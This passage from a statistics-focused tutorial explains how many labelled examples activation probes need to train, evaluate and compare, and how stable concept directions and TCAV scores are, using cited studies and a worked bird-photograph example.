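The number of labels a probe needs also depends heavily on the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared three concepts that a company might want to monitor in conversations with a language model: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the model's reply could harm somebody, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Other language models wrote the training conversations, and the probes learnt from between 10 and 590 of them.

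Checkervarty counted a probe as saturated once no further doubling of the data raised its AUROC by more than 0.01. When the models writing the data had detailed instructions, the high-stakes probes saturated at 110 to 170 conversations and the harm probes at 110 to 350. None of the instruction probes saturated before 350, and two of the four were still improving at 590.

The instruction concept needs more labels than the other two mostly because it covers a wider variety of conversations. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing for no good reason, contradicting a document the user supplied, or repeating an earlier answer when the question has changed. For any one kind of conversation, a probe made half its total gain with about 7 to 11 examples of that kind, whichever of the three concepts it was learning. But examples of one kind of failure to follow instructions helped the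 probe little with the others, while examples of one kind of high-stakes situation worked almost as well for the rest. This difference in transfer accounted for 79% of the gap in data needs between the instruction concept and the other two, and for 66% when Checkervarty repeated the test with real conversations.

Training counts such as "80 examples" leave out the separate set of labelled conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training. That set had 290 examples for harm, 404 for instructions and 1,908 for high stakes.

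Checkervarty also suggests a quick way to estimate the need. List the K kinds of example that the concept covers, train a probe on one kind, test it on the others, and call the average AUROC T. The mixed training set then needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind would. If the kinds transfer perfectly, T is 1 and R is 1. If they don't transfer at all, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For real conversations, the estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets. For generated ones, this was true of only 8 of 13.

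The auditor could divide her positives into hovering birds seen from the side, perched birds, birds facing the camera and distant silhouettes. If T were 0.8 (an invented figure), R would be 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 2.2, and she would need a little over twice as many photographs as for side views alone. Nobody has yet tested the formula on images, so this exercise is more useful for checking whether her training set is missing some kind of photograph.

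### Few positives, many negatives

A balanced set leaves most of the auditor's data unused, because it discards nearly all of CUB's more than 11,000 negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether keeping them helps.

They trained probes to detect spam e-mails from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter language model, and dishonest answers from those of a 70-billion-parameter one. They trained one version of each probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and another on a fixed number of negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty) regardless of the number of positives. For the linear probes, they weighted the training loss so that the rare positives counted as much in total as the negatives. They also tested whether the spam probes, trained on e-mails, worked on text messages.

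The table gives the average change from using the extra negatives for the five kinds of probe with the highest AUROC. Recall here is the share of positives a probe detects at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
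| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten positives or fewer, the extra negatives clearly helped the probes on data like their training data. By 50 positives, most of the benefit to AUROC had gone. On text messages, the extra negatives reduced recall in both ranges, perhaps because the probes had overfitted to ordinary e-mails.

The word "reliable" in the title needs qualification. Tyagi and Heimersheim removed examples that the language model itself seemed to get wrong, which makes the task easier. They also used test results to pick the five best kinds of probe, which somebody with only ten positive examples couldn't do because they would need all ten for training. They acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and that success with it doesn't guarantee success with subtler misbehaviour.

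They then asked a language model to write more spam based on the real examples. For the five best kinds of probe, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104. Adding the same number of real positives helped about as much. Averaged over all 13 kinds of probe, tripling worked slightly better. Increasing the number to 10 or 20 times the original made performance worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated e-mails were very similar, and the probes probably began to learn the generator's style.

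Larger models again tended to need fewer positive examples. In a family of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, their advantage was greatest with ten or fewer, though a larger model did not always beat the next smaller one.

If the auditor had found only ten needle-billed birds, she could try the same approach with 1,750 other photographs. She would have to check those for needle-billed birds first, because at CUB's corrected base rate of about 1.6%, a random 1,750 would include around 28. If she labelled them all as negatives, her training set would have nearly three times as many mislabelled positives as correctly labelled ones. Checking photographs for one rare feature is still quicker than labelling each of them in full.

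### Finding the number for one concept

Since the number of labels needed varies so much, the auditor needs to plot a *learning curve* for her own concept, showing how the probe's test accuracy changes with the number of training labels. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes how researchers extend the first part of such a curve to judge when they can stop collecting data.

Before she labels anything, she should decide how large a gain would justify doubling her training set. Suppose that she would do it for two percentage points but not for less. She labels a balanced pilot set of 160 photographs, in addition to her 100 test photographs, and trains probes on 20, 40, 80 and all 160 of them. For each of the smaller sizes, she draws 20 different random samples and averages the accuracies. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) uses the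 median instead, which is less sensitive to an unlucky draw. These results are invented:

| Training photographs | Average accuracy | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76.1% | – |
| 40 | 81.4% | 5.3 points |
| 80 | 85.1% | 3.7 points |
| 160 | 87.7% | 2.6 points |

To see past 160, she needs a formula for the curve. The usual choice, according to *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023), is a power law:

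error(n) = c + a × n^(−b)

Here c is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, and a and b describe how quickly the error falls toward c as labels are added. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also considers an exponential curve with two parameters and a version of the power law with four. A pilot study that measures error at only four training-set sizes can't support a four-parameter fit.

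Under the power law, going from n to 2n labels gains a × n^(−b) × (1 − 2^(−b)). Replacing n with 2n multiplies this by 2^(−b), so each doubling gains a fixed fraction of what the previous one gained. In the table, that fraction is about 0.7 both times (3.7/5.3 and 2.6/3.7). The next doubling, to 320 photographs, should therefore gain about 2.6 × 0.7 = 1.8 points. This is below her limit of two, so she can stop at 160.

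If she had set the limit at a gain of one point per doubling, she would have had to continue to 640 labels. Going from 320 to 640 should gain 1.3 points, and going from 640 to 1,280 about 0.9. But 640 labels would take 320 positives, and CUB has only 190.

When she stops at 88%, the probe is still about 6 points below its plateau of roughly 94%, because all the later doublings together would add 1.8 + 1.3 + 0.9 + …, or 2.6 × 0.7/(1 − 0.7). If she needs to be within two points of the plateau, she has to apply the limit to this sum, and she then needs 2,560 photographs. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) mentions a stopping rule of this second kind, called "probably close enough". *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) describes a rule between the two, which is to stop when using all the available data would improve performance by less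 than a set amount.

### When the curve misleads

Real curves are less regular than the invented one. In Checkervarty's experiments, one instruction probe had an AUROC of 0.616 with 110 examples and 0.619 with 170. A researcher who stopped at 170 for lack of progress would have missed a rise to 0.680 with 350 and 0.710 with 590. Another instruction probe was trained on conversations that a model had written from a general description of the concept, and adding more of them lowered its AUROC from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590.

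The tool-calling probes show a milder version of the problem. In four of the six models, the probes improved more when the training set grew from 450 to 900 examples than when it grew from 225 to 450. That can't happen under a power law, so either chance affected the measurements or the curves have a different shape. In either case, gains of one or two hundredths are hard to extrapolate from.

A power law may not describe the smallest training sizes, where a probe may have seen too few examples to do much better than guess. The drug-response study leaves out the sizes where the curve has not yet begun to follow the power law, and gives larger sizes more weight in the fit. Waiting for two small gains in a row before you stop adding examples is also safer than stopping after one.

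Repeated draws from one sample can make results at large training sizes look more certain than they are, because the draws overlap. The auditor has only one pilot set of 160 photographs, and any two samples of 120 drawn from it would share at least 80. Checkervarty's largest training sets overlapped even more, since each was a draw of 590 conversations from a set of 600. Results vary much less between such draws than they would between entirely new samples.

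The best way to check a fitted curve is to predict the next point before measuring it. The auditor's curve predicts about 89% accuracy for a probe trained on 280 photographs, and her probe got 90 out of 100 test photographs right. The two agree, but a test on 100 photographs would also have agreed with most nearby predictions. If a new measurement is far from the curve, she should refit the curve with the new point included.

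A team that has probed smaller versions of a model can also use those results to predict the probe error on a larger one. Wu and Wei fitted their formulas to the smaller models in a family and made predictions for the next larger one before training any probes on it. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

The number from the curve covers only training labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest budgeting for validation and test sets at the same time. If each is 1/η the size of the training set, the total is (1 + 2/η) times the number of training labels. With η = 4, a training set of 160 photographs brings the total to 240, including 40 for testing, fewer than the auditor's 100.

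## How many labels are needed to measure a probe or compare two

Learning curves help the auditor choose how many labelled photographs to train the probe on, but the auditor still has to decide how many to hold back for testing. Test labels are used to measure the probe, not to improve it, so the number needed depends on how precise the measurement has to be.

### The interval around one accuracy

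Each test photograph gives one of two results, right or wrong. If the probe's true accuracy is p, the share it gets right varies from one random sample of n photographs to the next with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), known as the *standard error*. For large n the share roughly follows a bell curve, and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of p. This gives the usual 95% confidence interval for a measured accuracy p̂:

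p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

At an accuracy of 85%, the interval is about ±7 percentage points with 100 test labels and ±2.2 with 1,000. To get it down to ±2, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.02² ≈ 1,225

A balanced test set of that size would take more than 600 photographs of needle-shaped bills, and CUB has 190.

The bell curve is a poor approximation in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 test items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a probe gets every item right or every item wrong. If it gets 20 out of 20 photographs right, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the probe's true accuracy is certain to be 100%.

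Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which, with z = 1.96, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For the auditor's 90 out of 100, it runs from 83% to 94%, while the usual formula gives 84% to 96%. With a thousand or more test labels, the two methods give nearly the same interval.

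Both formulas assume that the photographs are independent, but photographs of the same species probably aren't. If the probe fails on one rufous hummingbird, it may well fail on the next. Suppose that the 100 test photographs show 20 species, five photographs each, and that results within a species have a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure). The variance of the measured accuracy is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be with independent photographs, so the 100 photographs measure accuracy only about as precisely as 56 independent ones. Statisticians can correct the standard error for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals were still unreliable in small samples. Spreading the test photographs over more species helps more than adding photographs of the same few.

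### Rare concepts

A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. *Recall* is the share of needle-billed photographs that the probe finds, so only needle-billed photographs help to measure it. The auditor's test set has 50. If the probe finds 45 of them, recall is 90%, with a Wilson interval from 79% to 96%. Adding more negatives would not narrow that interval.

To measure a recall of 90% to within five points, she needs about 139 positives. That is nearly three-quarters of the needle-shaped bills in CUB and would leave 51 for training. If she labelled randomly drawn photographs to find them, she would need to label about 8,600, because only 1.6% of photographs are positives.

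The other kind of mistake is a *false alarm*, a photograph without a needle-shaped bill that the probe marks as having one. Suppose there are no false alarms among n negatives. If the true false alarm rate is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the f for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The earlier estimate of how many needle-shaped bills CUB's labels may have missed comes from this rule. With one false alarm, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

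If the probe raises no false alarms on the auditor's 50 test negatives, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. CUB has about 11,600 photographs without a needle-shaped bill, so that rate would produce roughly 700 false alarms across the collection. With a recall of 90%, the probe would find 171 of the 190 photographs with a needle-shaped bill, so four out of five of the photographs it marked could be mistakes. For at least nine in ten to be correct, it can raise no more than 19 false alarms, a rate of 0.16%. To be confident that the rate is that low, she would need about 1,800 test negatives with no false alarms.

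She can label that many negatives because they are plentiful and quick to check. A balanced test set is therefore suitable for testing whether the concept is readable from a layer, but not for testing how well the probe would search a large collection. For the search, she should put as many positives as she can spare into the test set, add many more negatives, and report recall and false alarms separately.

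### Cross-validation

With so few positives, the auditor may want to use every photograph for both training and testing. She can do this with *cross-validation*. She splits her 380 photographs into, say, five parts, trains a probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. The average of the five accuracies uses all 380 photographs.

Brain researchers have for years trained classifiers to tell from a brain scan what a person is looking at, which is much like probing a network. They also have few examples. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, collected the sample sizes of 642 brain-imaging studies and found a median of 89.

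Varoquaux then checked how far cross-validated accuracies differ from the true accuracy. In one experiment, he trained a linear classifier to separate two artificial groups of points, placed so that its accuracy would be 75%. He compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new points. This experiment and results from real brain scans gave the following margins. The measured accuracy has about a 5% chance of being too high by more than the margin, and the same chance of being too low by more than that.

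| Examples in total | Margin with cross-validation |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Sampling error alone would give a margin of ±7 points with 100 independent tests and ±4 with 300. Cross-validation has a wider margin, partly because the classifier changes with the training examples.

Many researchers use the spread between the parts as their error bar, but this understates the uncertainty because the five probes share most of their training photographs, so their results are not independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars calculated this way were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. Cross-validation would still give the auditor a more precise estimate of the probe's accuracy than her 100 held-back photographs do, but with 380 photographs she should expect a margin of five or six points rather than three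 or four.

### Choosing the best of 12 layers

So far the auditor has probed one layer. Many vision transformers have 12, and a natural next step is to probe every layer, test each probe on the same 100 photographs, and report the best result.

That result will be too high even if each of the 12 measurements is unbiased. Suppose that every probe has a true accuracy of 85%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the auditor picks the highest. The largest of 12 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen layer would appear to be nearly 91% accurate, although it is no better than the others. In practice the 12 probes tend to fail on the same photographs, which reduces the effect. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest measured accuracy averages about 89%. With 1,000 test photographs,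 the inflation is less than two points in either case.

Varoquaux shows how large the effect can be in real brain scans, taken while a person looked at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the two labels in alternate scanning sessions, so there was nothing to predict and the true accuracy was 50%. He then tried to predict the labels with nearly 50 versions of a standard analysis, which differed in ordinary choices such as how much to smooth the images. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. A researcher with four sessions could have tried a few dozen reasonable analyses and published an accuracy of 71% when the true accuracy was 50%.

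The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of labels and measure the probe on another. The auditor can do this without new photographs. She can cross-validate all 12 layers within her 280 training photographs, pick the best, train a final probe on all 280, and test it once on the 100 she held back. Those 100 photographs played no part in the choice, so the usual interval applies. The same method works for any other choice, such as regularisation strength. If she looks at the test result, changes something and tests again on the same 100, the usual interval no longer applies.

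If she reports all 12 accuracies instead of one, she needs wider intervals. Replacing 1.96 with 2.87 keeps the chance that any of the 12 intervals misses its true value below about 5%. At 85% accuracy and 100 photographs, each interval is then about ±10 points.

### Comparing two probes on the same photographs

The highest score is also weak evidence that a layer is better than the runner-up. To show that it is better, the auditor has to test the difference between the two scores, and she should score both probes on the same photographs.

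Photographs that both probes get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which is better. *McNemar's test*, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains for classifiers, uses only the ones on which they disagree. Let b be the number that only the first probe gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. If the two are equally accurate, b and c should be about equal, and the statistic

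χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose two probes disagree on 100 out of 1,000 photographs, with b = 65 and c = 35. Then χ² = 900/100 = 9, and the difference of three points is significant. A common correction for small counts replaces (b − c)² with (|b − c| − 1)² and gives 8.4.

When there are few disagreements, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, treating each disagreement as a coin toss. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, uses this exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

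The auditor's 100 test photographs will usually fall below that limit. If her two probes disagree on ten, a split of eight to two has a p-value of 0.11, which means a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. For a significant result, she would need a split of nine to one (p = 0.02), a difference of eight percentage points. The smallest difference that can be significant with 100 photographs is six points, and only if the probes disagree on just six photographs and all six favour the same probe.

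A significant result from a test this small will therefore exaggerate a modest difference. If the true gap is three points, she will either miss it or report a gap of at least six. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warn about this type of error in language model research, and add that it can distort a whole literature if only significant findings are published.

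McNemar's test also treats the two probes as fixed. It shows whether one is more accurate than the other, but training them on different photographs might reverse the order. To make a claim about the layers, the auditor should train each probe several times on different samples and check that the difference persists.

### How many photographs a comparison takes

Before collecting test labels, she can calculate the test's statistical power, which researchers usually want to be at least 80%. Card and colleagues recommend estimating it by simulation, which takes four steps:

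1. Assume a difference in accuracy and a rate at which the two probes agree.
2. From these, work out how often only the first probe is right and how often only the second is.
3. Let a computer generate thousands of imaginary test sets of size n with those frequencies, and run McNemar's test on each.
4. Count the share of test sets in which the result is significant and favours the better probe. This share is the power at size n.

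For McNemar's test, a formula gives nearly the same answer. If d is the share of photographs on which the probes disagree and g is the gap between their accuracies, 80% power takes about

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

Suppose the probes disagree on 10% of photographs and differ by three points, so that only the better one is right on 6.5% and only the worse one on 3.5%. Then n is about 870. Other combinations give these numbers:

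| Gap in accuracy | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |

The number of photographs needed rises in proportion to how often the two probes disagree and falls with the square of the gap between their accuracies. Testing both probes on the same photographs therefore reduces the number needed. If the auditor tested an 85% accurate probe and an 88% accurate one on separate samples, she would need about 2,030 photographs for each.

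Detecting a three-point difference between two layers takes a balanced set of 870 photographs, including 435 positives, so CUB is too small for that, though it is large enough for bigger differences. If a probe on the trained bird model gets 90% right, a probe on an untrained copy gets 75%, and they disagree on a quarter of the photographs, about 85 photographs are enough. The auditor's 100 are therefore probably enough to test the claim that training made the bill easier for a probe to read, but far too few to rank neighbouring layers.

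She can estimate d from validation photographs. Card and colleagues compared every pair of models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading test for language models, and found that agreement rates and gaps on validation data correlated almost perfectly with those on test data (r = 0.99). But each SQuAD 2.0 set has thousands of questions, and a gap measured on a small pilot is mostly noise. It is therefore safer to set g to the smallest gap that would matter to her conclusion, and to repeat the calculation for several values. Card and colleagues also advise against calculating power after the experiment from the observed difference.

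Researchers often neglect power. Card and colleagues calculated the smallest improvement over the best model of May 2020 that each test set in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks, could detect with 80% power. On the smallest test set, with 147 items, the detectable improvement was 5.3 points, but papers claiming a new record had improved on their baseline by an average of 1.7. On two others with about 1,800 items each, the detectable improvements were 1.6 and 1.0 points, and the average claimed improvements were about 0.6. They estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined would have had adequate power.

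### A method designed for probing datasets

Zhu and colleagues proposed the first method specifically for deciding how large a probing dataset should be. The method has three parts and applies when a researcher wants to know which of two *configurations* gives the better result, such as the same probe on the activations of two different networks.

To compare two probes, the researcher first measures their errors, R₁ and R₂, in a small pilot study. The researcher then sets the generalization bound to half the observed difference, |R₁ − R₂|/2, and solves for n, the number of labels, as Zhu and colleagues summarise on their poster. Finally, the researcher checks that this n gives a power of at least 80% by repeating Card and colleagues' simulations for several training runs.

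The bound gives a number of training examples, while statistical power depends on the number of test examples. The study connects the two by always using four times as many training sentences as test sentences.

One power check compared BERT with a copy damaged by 200 steps of training on scrambled sentences, using a task of spotting two swapped words. The difference was large, around 13 points in most of the pilots, and 256 test sentences were enough to detect it. The tense comparison between BERT and GloVe was harder and needed 4,096 test sentences, which corresponds to 16,384 for training.

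They also controlled the difficulty of a comparison by adding random noise to GloVe's vectors and comparing a probe on the noisy vectors with one on the originals. Less noise made the two harder to tell apart: about 1,024 test sentences were enough at a noise variance of 0.1, but up to 16,384 were needed at 0.03. The task, the probe and the original vectors stayed the same, so this increase of up to 16-fold came only from the smaller effect.

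The recommendations from the bound are much less useful. For BERT against GloVe, they repeated the pilot at five sizes:

| Test sentences in the pilot | Observed difference in error | Recommended training sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0344 | 324,563 |
| 256 | 0.0492 | 158,315 |
| 1,024 | 0.0355 | 303,516 |
| 4,096 | 0.0091 | 4,600,037 |
| 16,384 | 0.0320 | 373,513 |

The recommended number of sentences is inversely proportional to the square of the observed difference, so a pilot that finds a gap about a fifth as large leads to a recommendation 29 times as high. Zhu and colleagues attribute the outlier to training runs in which the probe ended up well short of its best performance. A researcher with only one pilot can't know which row of the table her pilot corresponds to.

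The recommended sizes have sufficient power, which they count in the method's favour, but any large enough size would. Since 16,384 training sentences were already enough here, even the lowest recommendation was almost ten times too high.

### A mistake in the bound

The bound also contains an error, at least in the preprint. It belongs to a standard family of results for a finite number of possible classifiers. If there are |F| of them, ε is the tolerated error and δ the accepted chance of failure, then

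n = 2 × (ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

A linear probe has D weights and an offset, and a computer typically stores each of these D + 1 numbers in 32 bits, which can take 2³² different values. Each number can vary independently of the others, so the number of possible probes, |F|, is (2³²)^(D+1), or 2^(32(D+1)). The preprint gives 2³² × (D + 1) because it adds the possibilities instead of multiplying them. The same mistake would give a lock with three dials of ten digits each 30 combinations instead of 1,000.

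For BERT, where D is 768, the correct count of classifiers raises ln|F| from 29 to about 17,057. In the comparison with the damaged BERT, the smallest pilot found a difference of 0.1313, so ε is about 0.066. The published recommendation is 22,263 training sentences, which the formula reproduces if δ is one in a hundred million. With the correct count, the recommendation becomes about 7.9 million. Relaxing δ to 5% would hardly change that, because nearly all of the total now comes from the number of classifiers.

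Like the bounds based on activation dimension, the corrected bound is a worst-case guarantee that requires millions of labels, and is just as impractical for setting a labelling budget. The original recommendations looked moderate only because of the miscount.

The power results come from simulated tests on the probes' actual predictions, so they don't depend on the bound. They are the part of the method worth keeping. The auditor can run a pilot to estimate how often her two probes disagree, choose the smallest gap she cares about, and simulate the test to find how many labels she needs.

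Zhu and colleagues call a comparison "collapsed" when the two configurations are equally good. They found one when comparing a linear probe with a small neural network on the swapped-words task, where even 16,384 test sentences did not separate the two. The bound still gave recommendations, which they describe as meaningless, of up to 7.8 million sentences. They suggest repeating the pilot on several small samples, or rotating which part of the data is used for testing, to see whether the difference stays close to zero.

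The auditor can also compute a 95% confidence interval for the difference, with a margin of 1.96 × √((d − g²)/n), where g is now the gap she measured. With 870 photographs, 10% disagreement and no measured gap between two layers, the margin would be 2.1 points. She could not claim that the layers are equal, but she could rule out a difference of three points and stop labelling.

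## How many examples it takes to fix a concept direction

The auditor relies on the direction of her probe's weight vector **w** when she deletes the bill direction from the activations, ranks photographs along it or computes a TCAV score. A probe can come close to its best accuracy while **w** is still far from the direction it would have with unlimited data.

### From a direction to a TCAV score

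Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors and the TCAV score in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They fit a linear probe to separate examples of the concept from random examples, then scaled its weight vector to length one to get the concept direction **v**.

They then measure how the model's output for a class responds to that direction. Let **a**(x) be the activations for photograph x, and let h be the function that the later layers apply to them to get the output for one class, such as "rufous hummingbird". The *sensitivity* of the class to the concept is

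S(x) = ∇h(**a**(x)) · **v**

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the output rises with each activation, so S(x) is the rate at which the output rises when the activations move a tiny step along **v**. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 48 of 60 rufous hummingbird photographs, the score is 0.8. A direction with no consistent effect should score around 0.5. The score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a class whose output barely rises still scores 1.0 if it rises on every photograph.

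Kim and colleagues checked TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying the reliability of the captions between networks. They then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the result. In another experiment, 30 images per concept were enough for "arms" to score higher than other concepts for the class "dumbbell", as earlier visualisations had suggested. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change with another 30 images.

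### Why accuracy settles before the direction

Suppose the activations of photographs with and without a needle-shaped bill form two round clouds of the same size, with centres D standard deviations apart. The best probe points straight from one centre to the other. For a probe that is off by an angle θ, the centres are only D cos θ apart, so

accuracy = Φ((D/2) cos θ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The cosine hardly changes near zero, so small and moderate angles cost little accuracy. The auditor's learning curve suggested a plateau of about 94%, which corresponds to a D of 3.1 and gives these values:

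| Angle from the best direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0° | 94.0% |
| 10° | 93.7% |
| 18° | 93.0% |
| 25° | 92.1% |
| 35° | 89.9% |

In this simple model, her accuracy of 90% means that her direction is about 35° off. Someone who trained a probe on the same number of other photographs would also be about 35° off, but with an error that points a different way. Independent errors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the angle between the two probes would be about 48°.

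The square of tan θ is inversely proportional to the number of training photographs. Reducing θ from 18° to 10° therefore takes more than three times as many photographs, and it raises accuracy by only 0.7 points, far too little to detect with a test set of 100. If she had relied on a learning curve for accuracy, she would have stopped adding photographs long before θ reached 10°.

### What more random examples achieve

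Positive examples of a concept are scarce, but random examples are easy to get. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much of the variation in a concept direction comes from the choice of random examples. They point out that the same model and concept might give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. In their setting, the number of positive examples, n, stays fixed while the number of random examples, N, grows. This matches common practice, since a concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples on average.

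Their main theorem is about logistic regression with a penalty on the length of the weight vector. If **w**_N is the vector fitted with N random examples and **w**_∞ is the one it approaches as N grows, then

√N (**w**_N − **w**_∞) → a multidimensional bell curve with mean zero and covariance Σ

The differences from **w**_∞ therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Wenkmann and Garreau measure variability by adding up the variances of all the weights. Under a further technical condition, this sum falls in proportion to 1/N, so using ten times as many random examples cuts it to a tenth.

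The theorem rests on four assumptions. First, the average of the positives lies among the random activations, so that some share of the random activations lies beyond it in every direction. Second, as random examples come to outnumber positives and the probe has to answer "no" more often, its offset b falls at the matching rate, with e^b shrinking as 1/N. Third, activations rarely take extreme values, which is always true if they have an upper and a lower limit. Fourth, **w**_N settles on a fixed vector. The theorem then shows how fast this happens and what shape the remaining errors have.

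Wenkmann and Garreau derive similar results for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin and is the default in the original TCAV software, and for the *difference of means*, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the random examples. A fourth result covers concept activation regions, a variant with curved boundaries.

They tested all four methods with N between 10 and 300. At each size they computed 50 directions from different random samples and measured how much these varied, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times. They used four kinds of data:

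- **Images:** "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50 and other image classifiers, including a vision transformer.
- **Tables:** "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000.
- **Text:** positive, negative and neutral adjectives in a BERT model for film reviews and in SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.
- **Images with text:** the three visual patterns again, in CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which process both pictures and words.

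They conclude that variability falls roughly as 1/N for every method and kind of data. The curves they fitted support this better for some methods than for others. Each has the form a/N + b, where b is the variability that would remain with unlimited random examples. By the theorem, b should be zero. At one of the two ResNet-50 layers they report, the fitted curves give these values:

| Method | Variability at N = 10 | Variability at N = 300 | Reduction |
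|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

A pure 1/N law would give a 30-fold reduction. The difference of means comes close, but the SVM hardly improves. One possible reason is that the software trains the SVM on examples in random order, which adds variation that a larger N doesn't remove.

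In further tests on the census data, the layer, activation scaling and penalty strength all affected the amount of variability but not its downward trend. The random starting values used in training made little difference. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise recalibrating N for each new model and layer.

### Why a TCAV score can stay noisy

Each sensitivity S(x) is a weighted sum of the direction's components, so its variance also falls as 1/N. But in most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off, because the score counts signs and some photographs have a sensitivity close to zero.

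Suppose that with 100 random examples the sensitivities have a standard error of 0.1. A photograph with a true sensitivity of 0.3 gets the wrong sign in about one run in 700, while one with a true sensitivity of 0.02 gets the wrong sign in 42% of runs. Reducing that 42% to 2% would take 10,000 random examples. If a photograph's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its sign would keep flipping between runs however many examples were used.

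The flips tend to happen together, because photographs of one class have similar gradients and a small turn of the direction affects them all. If 20 out of 100 photographs are borderline, the standard deviation of the score (on a scale from 0 to 100) is about two points when they flip independently and ten points when they all flip at once.

How much this matters depends on the model and method. For logistic regression on ResNet-50, the fitted curves level off at a standard deviation of two to four points, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. For the SVM on the census data, they level off at 23 to 31 points, so a single score is almost useless.

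The remedy is to compute the score several times with separate sets of random examples and take the average. For s independent runs, the variance of the average is 1/s times that of a single run. With a fixed total of R random examples, each run gets N = R/s of them, and putting this into the fitted curve gives

variance of the average = (a/N + b)/s = a/R + b/s

Splitting the examples therefore leaves the first term unchanged and reduces the second. For the ResNet-50 layer in the table above, with R = 2,000, the standard deviation is 3.7 points for a single run and 0.9 points for the average of 20 runs with 100 examples each.

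Very small runs pull the average score toward 0.5, an effect this formula leaves out. Their directions are noisier, so the sign of each photograph's measured sensitivity is closer to random. A photograph with a true sensitivity of 0.1 has a positive measured sensitivity in 84% of runs with 100 random examples, but in only 69% of runs with 25.

For a stable direction, such as one for steering a model or removing a bias, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as the computing budget allows. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend averaging several runs, each with a modest number of random examples.

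### The error that random examples leave in place

The analysis so far treats the set of positive examples as fixed. The probe ends up at the vector **w**_∞ for one particular set of, say, 50 photographs of needle-shaped bills, and a different 50 would give a different **w**_∞.

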